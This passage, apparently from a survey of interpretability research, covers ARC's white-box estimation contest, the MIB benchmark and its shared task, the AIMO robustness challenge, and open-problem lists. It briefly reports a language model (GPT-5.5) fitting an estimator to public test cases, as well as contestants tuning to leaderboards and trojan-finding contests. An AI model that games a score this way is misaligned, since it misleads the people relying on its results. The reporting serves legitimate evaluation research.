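With weights of 3 and 4, the weight vector has length 5 and the average output is about 2. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normally distributed or independent. ARC's own method, cumulant propagation, carries averages, variances and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher-order statistics that describe skew and other departures from a normal distribution. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it beats sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. But its errors build up as networks get deeper.

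| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date in 2026 | 28 May | 18 June | 18 August |
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network, in operations | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Prizes | None announced | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In every phase, the budget is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists the first set of prizes as $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the three best scores, and $10,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. Phase 2 doubles each amount.

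An entry's score on a network is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used:

score = error × max(0.1, computation used/budget)

Lower scores are better. An early version of the rules used 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the change to 0.1 let later entries improve their scores much more by using little compute.

### Trouble with the meter

The score depends on counting operations fairly, which proved difficult. AIcrowd's counting library, flopscope, records each arithmetic operation. In Phase 1, contestants could also compute outside the library, and AIcrowd converted the extra running time into operations.

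Partway through the challenge, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) announced new rules for counting operations against the compute budget. High-precision arithmetic now counted twice as much as ordinary precision, and copying data began to count too. These rules could change a score even if the method stayed the same. *Phase 1 write-up* records in a correction that the score of one entry based on cumulant propagation went from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 17.7 × 10⁻⁷. Later, an entrant found that flopscope did not count the additions in one kind of matrix operation, which roughly doubled the budget. The entrant reported the bug and declared their own best score invalid.

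AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) banned all computation outside flopscope, except for up to 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. It also cut each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10.

Contestants could also tune their methods to the networks on the public leaderboard. In Phase 1, AIcrowd ran each entry on 50 public networks and 50 hidden ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner (2026) pointed to an entry whose computation varied between the public networks but was identical on all the hidden ones, which would be very unlikely by chance. AIcrowd replied that it would decide the prizes using only a fresh set of networks, run after the phase closed.

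The two best public scores in Phase 1 were far lower than any published method could explain. AIcrowd removed both in a final recalculation, and no technical explanation has appeared.

### What language models contributed

ARC encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked. One of its stated reasons for holding the contest was to see whether models could make progress on its research by improving a well-defined score, though it wasn't sure it would learn anything general from code written mostly by models.

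Many entrants accepted the offer. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, as a co-author. Another entrant wrote an 82-page report and said they had not edited any code by hand during the contest. The models also found shortcuts. One entrant noticed a sudden improvement and asked a second model to check the work. The second model found that the first, GPT-5.5, had fitted the estimator to the public test cases.

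This makes it harder to interpret what entrants say about their methods. ARC asked them to label any explanation they had taken from a language model without checking. Some did, including the entrant who submitted the best-documented sampling entry in Phase 1.

### Sampling at fixed points

That entry runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs, so the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the network. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes the entry in detail.

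These networks have no constant terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. The contestant can therefore account for the input's length separately and average only over directions, which are points on a sphere. Carefully arranged points can cover the sphere evenly, without the gaps and clusters that random points leave. This entry uses a "spherical 5-design", an arrangement that gives the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 5.

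Six equally spaced points do the same on an ordinary circle. The average of x² around a circle of radius 1 is ½. At the six points, x² is 1, ¼, ¼, 1, ¼ and ¼, which also averages ½. A deep ReLU network is not a polynomial, so the points only approximate its average, but they do so much more accurately than random points.

AIcrowd's sampling reference had a mean squared error of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ on the public networks. The fixed points reduced this to 2.42 × 10⁻⁷, 2.7 times better. The entry also used only 64% of the budget, so its score was 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, 4.2 times better than the reference. The saving came from a known shortcut for multiplying matrices, which replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven. Applying it recursively five times leaves 7⁵ = 16,807 block products instead of 8⁵ = 32,768. In skye_nygaard's own tests, the shortcut improved the score by a factor of 1.54 and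 left the error unchanged.

So this entry improved greatly on sampling without explaining anything about any network. It used the weights almost entirely to run the network.

### Did the leaders read the weights?

Much of the public evidence about other entries comes from jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a summary of entrants' write-ups that a contestant compiled with a language model's help. These are some of the public results it gives, along with the two above:

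| Entry | Method | Error (× 10⁻⁷) | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIcrowd's reference | Random sampling | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed points | 2.42 | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Fixed points with a correction from the weights | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Statistics deduced from the weights | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Pepper | Learned formulas applied to the weights | 150 | 19.5 |
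| ednacob | Unpublished | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Among the published methods, those that sampled more cleverly clearly did better than those that used only the weights. At least four teams built the same set of points. Many entries also made limited use of the network's structure, but they found that structure by sampling. They ran a small pilot sample to identify neurons that were always on or always off, then simplified the calculation for those neurons.

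Reading the weights still helped as a supplement to sampling. Team Puffi estimated the ninth layer's statistics from the weights, compared them with the sampled ones, and used the difference to correct the final answer. In the team's tests, this reduced the error by 17.6%.

To test how well weight-based methods could do in principle, another entrant gave an estimator the true averages and covariances at every layer. This estimator would have scored about 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than any published entry in the table. The result suggests that weight-based methods might work at this size, but that nobody could calculate those statistics accurately enough through 32 layers.

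The leading entry, by ednacob, is the most interesting and the least understood. A third entrant published a computer-checked proof that no fixed set of up to 66,048 points can do more than about 0.02% better than the popular arrangement, as long as every point has a positive weight. The proof applies to an idealised network of infinite width, so it isn't a strict limit for this contest. But ednacob's error is about a fifth of what that arrangement usually gives, which suggests that the method adapts to each network. Other entrants had found that reweighting the points for each network could produce an improvement of about this size, but they could only find the right weights by looking at the correct answers.

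### What a good score rewards

An entrant can win by sampling, so a good score here, as in Acelas's puzzles, does not show that the entrant understands the network. ARC's proposal partly addresses this by defining an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, which excludes estimates based on examples, however accurate they are. But the score doesn't show whether an estimate meets this condition, so a person has to read the method.

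ARC anticipated this and allowed black-box methods from the start, writing that "we ultimately want the best-performing algorithm". This is reasonable for an organisation that wants to know whether an AI system is safe, since a reliable warning is useful whatever method produces it. ARC also strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Phase 1 gives little support to this expectation but doesn't refute it, since contestants had less than two months.

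ARC has a separate prize for the kind of method it hopes for. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC favors new mechanistic ideas that improve performance and gives less weight to sampling, finely tuned constants and code nobody can decipher. ARC awards this prize at its own discretion, much as Casper judged the explanations of his two networks.

A mechanistic method might win without helping anyone understand the network, for example by tracking millions of covariances to predict an average. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability.

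### A shape that favours reading the weights

The best approach also depends on the shape of the network. AIcrowd says that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, and that it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. jamesrahenry compared a simple weight-based method with plain sampling, using equal compute, and found them about equally accurate at Phase 1's size of 256 neurons and 32 layers. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the weight-based method was more accurate up to a depth of around 48 layers or more, so it should do well in a network with 16.

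Early Phase 2 results fit this prediction. One entrant who tracked third- and fourth-order statistics reported an error of about 0.21 × 10⁻⁷ using a quarter of the budget. The public leaders on 10 September had errors of 0.17 to 0.20 × 10⁻⁷ and used about 15% of the budget. A simpler entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), combines the two approaches by giving three quarters of the weight to an estimate from the network's covariances and one quarter to random sampling. It reports a result 25% better than its baseline.

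AIcrowd set the Phase 2 submission deadline at 17 October 2026, and an entrant's forum post gives 15 November as the date for announcing winners. Neither phase appears to have public final standings or prize decisions yet. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), winners must release their code under an open-source licence or give up the prize. If ednacob's entry wins a prize, other researchers should be able to check whether it reads the weights.

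## Shared tasks, leaderboards and large prizes

ARC's contest ranks methods for estimating the outputs of random networks. Other contests rank methods for interpreting trained language models, and the main one grew out of the 2025 benchmark MIB. Mueller and colleagues built MIB because researchers often tested new methods with their own measures, which made it hard to tell whether a method improved on earlier ones.

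### Two tracks and four tasks

In MIB's first track, a method must find the circuit for a task, including the connections between its parts. In the second, it must find where the model keeps a particular intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Both tracks draw on four tasks:

- **Names.** The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
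- **Arithmetic.** It adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits.
- **Colour questions.** The prompt states the colour of an object, then asks for it with four options.
- **Science questions.** These are multiple-choice questions at school level.

Researchers had studied the first two tasks extensively. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because researchers had hardly studied them. If everyone works on the same few tasks, methods may improve only on those tasks.

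The main models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Llama with 8 billion. The benchmark leaves out model-task pairs with accuracy below 75%, because a circuit for a task is only worth looking for if the model can do the task. GPT-2 Small gets 92% on the names task but 6% on the colour questions.

### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit, the scoring program overwrites everything outside it with activations from a second input that has a different correct answer. Suppose that the intact model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a margin of 4, and that overwriting the whole model turns this into a margin of −4. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 2, its faithfulness is

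f = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

An entrant has to supply circuits of many sizes, or rank all the connections so that the program can build the circuits. MIB combines the results into two measures. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

This invented example uses only three sizes:

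| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| **CMD** | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Method B scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. Its middle circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out parts that push towards the wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues consider both measures legitimate. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help with a task, while CMD is better for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

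Sizes from a fifth of the connections upwards take up 80% of the width of the graph, so CPR mostly reflects fairly large circuits.

The best baseline overall, EAP-IG-inputs, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. The exact method, which overwrites the connections one at a time and measures the effect, is much slower and didn't always do better. This may be because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, or because the effect of overwriting one connection doesn't reliably predict the effect of overwriting many together.

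### Finding the carried digit

Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 the way children learn to, by adding 7 and 5, carrying the 1 and getting 42. An entrant in the second track claims that certain features of the activations hold the carried digit. The scoring program runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copies those features into the run on 17 + 25. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32. The score is the percentage of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

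The methods differ in what they treat as a feature. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the activations that pass the test as often as possible. Two others learn only which units to select, either from the ordinary dimensions of the activations or from the features of a published sparse autoencoder. The crudest method copies all the activations at one position. These are the average scores across the layers of Gemma-2, a model with 2 billion parameters:

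| Units | Colour: position of the answer | Colour: answer letter | Science: position of the answer | Science: answer letter | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 79 | 95 | 76 | 88 | 31 |
| Ordinary dimensions | 56 | 89 | 63 | 82 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48 | 76 | 54 | 70 | 32 |
| Everything | 43 | 62 | 43 | 63 | 30 |

Sparse autoencoder features did worse than the ordinary dimensions on the multiple-choice tasks and, at best, about as well across the benchmark, though they are supposed to be better units. This is a serious result, but it applies to particular published autoencoders and to values that the researchers had thought of in advance. MIB doesn't test whether an autoencoder can suggest a hypothesis that researchers don't yet have, which is how the auditors in Anthropic's game used one.

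The last column shows a weakness in the benchmark's ground truth. Gemma was not designed to represent a carried digit, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that it may not do so, in which case even a perfect method would fail.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into a contest. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for circuits. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the entry with the best CPR. For each connection, it averages the importance scores from three existing methods and from the team's own variant of a fourth. Another team, led by Nikankin, resampled the training examples and removed connections whose effect switched between helpful and harmful. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives these scores on the private test set, with CPR first and CMD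 second:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Nikankin's team | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

The organisers concluded that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure. They also thought combining methods and filtering out unstable connections were promising. They did not compare running times, and most entries covered only some of the tasks and models.

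The gains in CMD are tiny because the baseline was already close to zero on the names task. On the colour questions with Llama, where there was more room to improve, Nikankin's method did much worse than the baseline (0.45 against 0.14). A third circuit team, which scored whole paths from input to output, reached a CPR of 2.24 on the names task with GPT-2 Small but only 0.35 with Qwen.

One team entered the track on intermediate values, with two extensions of DAS. On questions about cities, the team raised Llama's average score for finding the country from 58 to 70. On the carried digit, the one extension they tested scored 53, compared with 54 for plain DAS. The more flexible extension used a small neural network during training. The organisers warned that such a tool can find almost any value, including values the model doesn't use, and wanted further checks before accepting that the features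 were real.

For 2026, BlackboxNLP announced a Reproducibility Challenge. Participants choose a published interpretability paper and check it, for example by strengthening its baselines, removing parts of its method or testing the method on other models. The organisers welcome negative results. Submissions closed at the end of July, and the workshop will take place in Budapest on 28 October.

### Sound or spurious mathematics

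A newer contest concerns a property of a whole model rather than the location of a mechanism. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes to test whether a method can tell if a language model solved a mathematics problem robustly or used a brittle shortcut. The contest uses some of the best models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a separate competition in which AI systems solve new olympiad-level problems. AIMO's third edition attracted more than 4,000 teams. NeurIPS (2026) accepted the interpretability contest as one of 16 in this year's programme.

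The organisers obtain their answer key by varying the problems. One problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a certain segment. Mathematicians replaced the side lengths with blanks and wrote a short program that calculates the correct answer for any suitable lengths, so the organisers can produce as many variants as they like. A model that has worked out the geometry should still answer correctly when the lengths change, unlike one that has memorised a published answer.

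Each test case consists of a problem, a model that solves the original version, and a type of variation. The label is 0 if the model gets most of the variants wrong and 1 (robust) otherwise. The organisers plan to leave out unclear cases, which matters because under this rule alone, a model that fails 40% of the variants would be labelled robust.

There are 150 problems for development and 30 secret ones for the final test. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 development cases and 240 test cases. The organisers say that half of the problems in each set are new. Entries run on the organisers' servers, without internet access, for up to an hour per problem.

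Štefánik and colleagues tried two baselines on one model with 8 billion parameters. A simple classifier that used the model's activations was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Another that used signs of the model's confidence during reasoning was right 69% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points.

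The labels record how a model behaves, not how it reasons. A model may fail a variant because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder, or pass every variant using an unsound method. An entrant might also succeed without interpreting the model, by rewording each problem and checking whether the answer stays the same. The contest would still help someone choose between models, but a winning entry would need closer study before it counted as evidence about mechanisms.

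No results are available yet for the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. According to the Fields Model Initiative's contest website, submissions close on 25 October 2026 and a workshop follows on 11 December.

### Martian's million dollars

Martian, a company that works on interpretability, has announced $1 million for research in the field, with a focus on models that write code. The money covers grants for promising projects and awards for finished work. Applications were due by 1 February 2026.

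Martian lists four weaknesses of current interpretability: findings often fail to generalise, engineers can't use them, they explain only part of a behaviour, and the methods don't scale to the largest models. It will award money according to how much progress a paper could make on these weaknesses, not for a specific result named in advance. It prefers code because people can run a program, inspect its intermediate states and test whether it is correct.

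The company thanks nine researchers, including Casper and Nanda, for reviewing the call, but does not appear to have named any judges or announced any awards. The call's terms are broad, so the choice of winners will depend heavily on who the judges are.

Martian's most useful contribution so far may be its warning against "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with one another. If all the methods are weak, the best one will still look impressive, so Martian wants comparisons with simple alternatives such as prompting or further training. MIB's circuit track is open to this criticism because it compares circuit-finding methods with one another and with random circuits. These comparisons are enough to choose between the methods, but they can't show that finding circuits is worth the effort.

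### A rank or a secret

A leaderboard rewards entrants for beating each other, even if none of them succeeds, whereas a contest with a one-off secret rewards only finding it. In Casper's competition, an entrant either found that a spoon was the trigger or didn't. Such a contest can show that every available method fails, as happened with two of Jane Street's three large models. In the 2023 trojan contest, which had a leaderboard, the organisers had to rank teams even though their guesses at the triggers were barely better than random sentences.

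Leaderboards measure small improvements better than competitions to find secrets do. An increase in CPR from 1.63 to 1.88 may be real progress, but testing whether a method can find a single secret would not detect it. A leaderboard also tests a method on hundreds or thousands of examples, whereas Casper's competition had four secret trojans, so a lucky guess could change the rankings. People can also use a leaderboard for years, while a secret no longer works as a test once someone publishes it.

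Reusing a test set gives entrants feedback that they can use to tune their entries. Casper allowed one guess per trojan. The AIMO contest's leaderboard will show scores on the secret problems in real time, though the organisers limit the number of submissions. With 240 test cases, random guessing typically scores within about 3 points of 50%, but the best of 100 independent random entries would probably score around 58%.

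### How tuning would show

The clearest sign of overfitting is a worse score on new data. Mondorf and colleagues tuned part of their method to the contest's measures, choosing the settings that minimised CMD minus CPR on the validation examples, but their scores did not get worse on the private test set. Their average CPR was 1.76 on the public test set and 1.83 on the private one, and their average CMD was 0.03 on both. The private version of the names task also uses names and objects that don't appear in the public one, so the method had not just adapted to particular words.

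A private test can't detect tuning to the measure itself, since it uses the same measure, but a judge can check for it with a second measure. Mondorf and colleagues report a slightly stronger baseline on the private set than the organisers do, with an average CPR of 1.59 and an average CMD of 0.03. Against that baseline, their entry improved CPR by 0.24 and left CMD unchanged, so their circuits got better at the task without getting closer to the model's own behaviour. Their CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 Small means that the circuits, on average, recovered well over twice the full model's preference for the right name. Exceeding the full model is a legitimate way to win on CPR, but it is weak evidence that the circuits explain the model better.

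Judges can also test a method on a network whose circuit is already known. MIB includes a small model with a planted circuit, built in the same way as those in InterpBench, and scores how well a method ranks the planted connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71 on this model and a simpler gradient method scored 0.78, even though EAP-IG-inputs had a far better CMD on GPT-2 Small (0.03 against 0.28). One small model isn't enough to decide which ranking to trust, but the disagreement is a reason to test on more models with planted circuits. No entry in the shared task has a published score on MIB's planted-circuit model.

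A network with random weights would be a good control for the flexible tools in the other track. If a tool also finds the country or the carried digit in that network, the tool has learned the value itself instead of finding it in the model.

The AIMO organisers have planned some of these checks. They will break down results by model, type of variation, and whether a problem is old or new, so a method that relies on recognising published problems should do visibly worse on the new ones. They could also test the final entries on a few problems written after submissions close, which no entrant could have tuned to.

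## Writing a list of open problems and following it up

Publishing a list of open problems is probably the easiest way to direct other people towards a question, because a researcher only has to know the field well enough to see what is missing. A shared task also needs data, servers and judges. Keeping a list accurate takes more work than publishing it, and so does finding out whether anyone used it.

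### Nanda's list

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in December 2022 and January 2023, set out research questions in nine categories, with a post for each category, an introduction and a guide to getting started. He wrote mainly for newcomers, arguing that the field was young and that beginners could still make interesting discoveries by studying small models or models that someone else had trained. He chose concrete problems on which people could make progress quickly. He warned that he had left out many important but less concrete directions, so the list was not a ranking of what the field most needed.

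Each category post explains why the area matters, gives practical tips and resources, and then lists the problems. For example, the *200 COP in MI* post on tools and techniques begins with the difficulty of finding a circuit among the huge number possible in a network and then verifying it. Nanda also provided some tools for this work. His software library TransformerLens makes it easier to examine and edit a language model's activations, and his website Neuroscope showed the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in several models.

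He graded the problems from A to D and stressed that the grades were rough guesses. The numbers in this table come from a later public table on Coda, a platform for shared documents:

| Grade | Nanda's description | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for beginners, who might need a few days to two weeks after some preparation | 64 |
| B | Approachable for beginners, but likely to take at least several weeks | 169 |
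| C | Harder or vaguer, and could easily take an intern two or three months | 91 |
| D | Exciting and ambitious, but only a rough idea that needs a lot of planning | 15 |

Nanda thought newcomers tended to make one of two mistakes. Some believed they had to master the field before trying any research, while others expected research to be easy and, when they got stuck, concluded that they had failed. He advised them to choose a problem that excited them, look for a collaborator, and ask junior researchers such as PhD students for guidance, since senior researchers have less time. He considered a failed project a big win if the person learned something from it.

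### What makes an entry workable

A beginner can learn from a good entry which network to study, what to do first and how to recognise an answer. One A-grade entry reads: "Understand IOI in the Stanford mistral models. Does the same circuit arise?" IOI is indirect object identification, the task that MIB tests with Mary and John. Redwood Research had already published code for finding the circuit in GPT-2 Small, and the entry advises solvers to copy it almost exactly. The solver therefore has a named set of models, a first experiment and a known circuit for comparison, and the result would be informative whether or not the same circuit arises.

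Another A-grade entry asks, "Does dropout create a privileged basis?" It concerns a toy model that squeezes a long list of features, x, into a smaller hidden layer and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Rotating the hidden layer means replacing W with RW, where R is a rotation matrix and RᵀR is therefore the identity. The product in the formula becomes

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

Rotating the hidden space, which replaces W with RW, doesn't change the model's output, so lining features up with individual hidden neurons gives the model no advantage. Dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, changes this. If M is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each dropped neuron and 1 for the rest, the product WᵀW becomes WᵀMW. After a rotation it is WᵀRᵀMRW, which is generally different, so the individual neurons are no longer equivalent to any other set of directions.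 Features could therefore plausibly line up with the neurons (a "privileged basis"), and someone working on the problem can check this by training the model with and without dropout.

By contrast, another entry reads "What's up with few-shot learning? How does it work?" Few-shot learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The entry names no model or experiment, and a solver could work on it for years without knowing whether to stop. However, the trackers shorten some entries, and their maintainers advise people to read Nanda's original post before starting.

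A forum question, *In your preferred area of AI alignment*, uses a stricter definition of a concrete problem, requiring that a neutral third party can consistently tell whether a proposed solution succeeds. Someone recommended Nanda's list in reply, but much of it doesn't meet this standard. Even for the Stanford models, a judge would have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. In six entries, Nanda simply tells readers to "choose your own adventure".

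The strict definition suits a challenge, but it would be too demanding to apply to every entry on a list. An entry precise enough for a neutral judge often already contains the hypothesis, so a list of only such entries would leave out the work of finding the hypothesis, which Casper considered the hard part.

Nanda's later suggestions for applicants to MATS, a research training programme, are more specific about which model and data to use. In *MATS Applications*, he proposes studying the written reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's r1. Applicants could start by giving the model a standard set of maths problems, editing a step in its reasoning that seems important, and seeing what changes. He mostly leaves it to them to decide what would count as a result.

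### Two public trackers

Nanda's posts had no central record of who was working on what. Jay Bailey, a reader, wanted to see all the problems in one place and sort them by difficulty, so he made the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has one column for finished work and another for people who are working on a problem or would like to. Bailey also hoped to help people find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. A volunteer, Kunvar, later built the Coda version, which is easier to filter.

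Anyone could propose a change by leaving a comment, but a maintainer had to approve the change. The maintainers asked people to date their claims on problems so that others could tell whether someone had "expressed interest yesterday or two years ago".

Despite the title, the Coda table has 339 entries, partly because it splits some questions into parts. For instance, Nanda asked whether a larger model fixes the mistakes that induction heads make in a smaller one, and the trackers list three kinds of mistake in separate rows. Ten rows concern ways of comparing two models, and most of these depend on a tool that has yet to be built and is listed as a problem in an earlier row. Any percentage of problems solved therefore depends heavily on how the person counting divides them.

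### The bet on how many would be solved

In July 2023 the trackers listed existing work for 12 problems. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) let people bet play money on how far that number would rise. In September 2024 the forecast was 23%, or 46 of the 200 problems.

The market resolved at 14%. Its creator found 29 problems with existing work, divided by 200 to get 14.5%, and rounded down. The number of listed problems had grown by 17 in 17 months.

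The answer would have been quite different with another reasonable method:

| Problems counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29, from both trackers | 200, as in the title | 14.5% |
| 29, from both trackers | 339, the number of entries | 8.6% |
| 13, from the Coda table in May 2026 | 339, the number of entries | 3.8% |

The trackers also differ. The market's creator found 28 of the 29 in Bailey's spreadsheet, but even in 2026 the Coda table lists fewer than half that many. Of the first 98 entries, about 18 have linked work in the spreadsheet and nine have it in the Coda table.

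"Solved" in the market's title is misleading too, because its rules counted any problem with existing work. One of the Coda entries counts because of a hackathon project whose creator called it "rushed and crude". In the spreadsheet, someone describes a student project on modular subtraction as a partial solution. But many people may have solved a problem without telling the maintainers. So 14% is best understood as the share of problems with some reported work, and it isn't a reliable estimate of how many had been solved.

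### Where the recorded work is

The Coda document's *Card View for COP* groups the entries by category. The table below compares its contents in May 2026 with the odds from a second market, Manifold's *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems*, in which a handful of traders bet on which categories the solved problems would come from.

| Category | Entries | With existing work | Traders' forecast of the share of solved problems |
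|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 | 14% |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 4 | 27% |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 4 | 17% |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | 1 | 6% |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 0 | 7% |
| Techniques, tools and automation | 59 | 3 | 11% |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 1 | 5% |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | 0 | 5% |

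The traders correctly expected the most from circuits in real language models and from algorithmic problems, which together account for eight of the 13. They were too optimistic about toy language models, for which neither tracker lists any existing work.

Difficulty seems to have mattered. Seven of the 13 are among the 64 A-grade entries, four are among the 169 B-grade entries, two are among the 91 C-grade entries, and none has a D. One would expect this from a list for beginners, though 13 is a small number to divide among four grades.

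All three successes in the techniques category involved writing a program that automatically finds a particular type of attention head, such as induction heads. Nanda suggested adding each program to TransformerLens. It may have helped that solvers knew what to make and where to put it. But nobody has recorded any work on a fourth entry, which is worded almost identically and is for a program to find translation heads.

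The empty row for learned features is harder to interpret. This is the largest category, and 25 of its entries have an A. But many entries just ask people to look through neurons for interesting ones, so someone could spend a weekend on "Explore random neurons!" and have nothing to link to afterwards.

### From entries to papers

Neither tracker has a place to record whether the authors of a piece of work had seen the list. Some entries nevertheless contain clues.

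The best evidence of influence comes from people who reported their own attempts. One problem on the list is how models continue familiar sequences, such as "Monday, Tuesday". A hackathon participant wrote in the Coda table that they had done some preliminary work on it and had found attention heads that helped with more than one kind of sequence. They hoped to improve the work later. For the same problem, the spreadsheet also links to a post on how GPT-2 Small handles time and to a December 2023 paper that continued that work. Both are listed as "related work", which suggests that someone noticed the resemblance afterwards.

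Other links are more tentative. Nanda asked what happens when one network learns several algorithmic tasks, and whether it uses the same circuits as networks that learn one task each. The spreadsheet links to a February 2024 paper that, according to a note, "may tackle the problem". For the question about five-digit addition and subtraction, it links to an account that Philip Quirke published in October 2023, with a note that transformer addition "is now explained". The same link appears under a separate question about two-digit addition in larger models. Quirke's account may be a good answer to the five-digit question, but explaining a small network trained on addition doesn't establish how a large language model adds.

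The spreadsheet's entry on the dropout question is an example of a simple answer. It records that Lewis Smith thinks dropout creates a privileged basis, and links to his results.

The Coda table omits much of the research that fits the list best. One problem on the list is to find quantitative ways to confirm or disprove that something is a true circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* does this with statistical tests. Another is to run two versions of a model on a lot of text and look for the largest differences in their activations. Minder and colleagues did much the same in 2025 and found readable traces of fine-tuning. Nanda also asked for cases in which one kind of ablation gives misleading results and another doesn't. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn came across one in Casper's image network, and Yavuz later found another in a language model.

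These resemblances show that the trackers miss relevant results, including some that would be very useful to a newcomer. The spreadsheet also doesn't link to McDougall's October 2023 puzzle, which gave solvers a network that sorts a list, in nearly the same format as one of Nanda's beginner problems. Still, it's possible that none of the researchers used the list, because a knowledgeable person who writes down several hundred natural questions will inevitably anticipate some later work.

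### Problems overtaken by new methods

Nanda's entries on superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, mostly predate the widespread use of sparse autoencoders. One is to train a small language model with extremely wide MLP layers and see whether superposition disappears. Another is to make ten copies of each neuron in a trained model, add noise and train it further. Both would give the model more neurons for its features. A sparse autoencoder separates the features without changing the model, so researchers who adopted it had less reason to try either proposal.

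The category on learned features has aged in a similar way. Its problems were written for people studying individual neurons, and one, for example, is to find out whether any neuron responds to just one thing. Researchers can now use a sparse autoencoder to separate the features and study those instead. Some of the tools also dated quickly, and Nanda was soon telling people to use a newer OpenAI website in place of Neuroscope.

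In July 2024 he added a note to the list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. His main example was that it left out sparse autoencoders. He hoped to find time for a second version one day.

Some of the older questions kept their value. Sparse autoencoder features did poorly in MIB, so a maintainer who had deleted every entry about neurons in 2024 would have been too hasty. Marking such entries with the method that overtook them and the date would probably be better, so that people can reconsider them if the new method works poorly.

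### Apollo's list

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published more than 45 project ideas in the same month. Its interpretability team had finished several projects and had more ideas than it could take on. The team praised Nanda's list for helping people enter the field, but said that it was over a year and a half old and that many of its ideas no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. A commenter, evidently Nanda, agreed that his list was "SO out of date".

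About half of Apollo's ideas are about improving sparse autoencoders and related models such as transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's computation using a few active features. Other ideas range from the mathematics of learning to the philosophy of explanation. Apollo's researchers listed the proposer's first name with each idea and invited readers to get in touch, but did not grade the ideas by difficulty. They said that not everyone on the team considered every idea a high priority.

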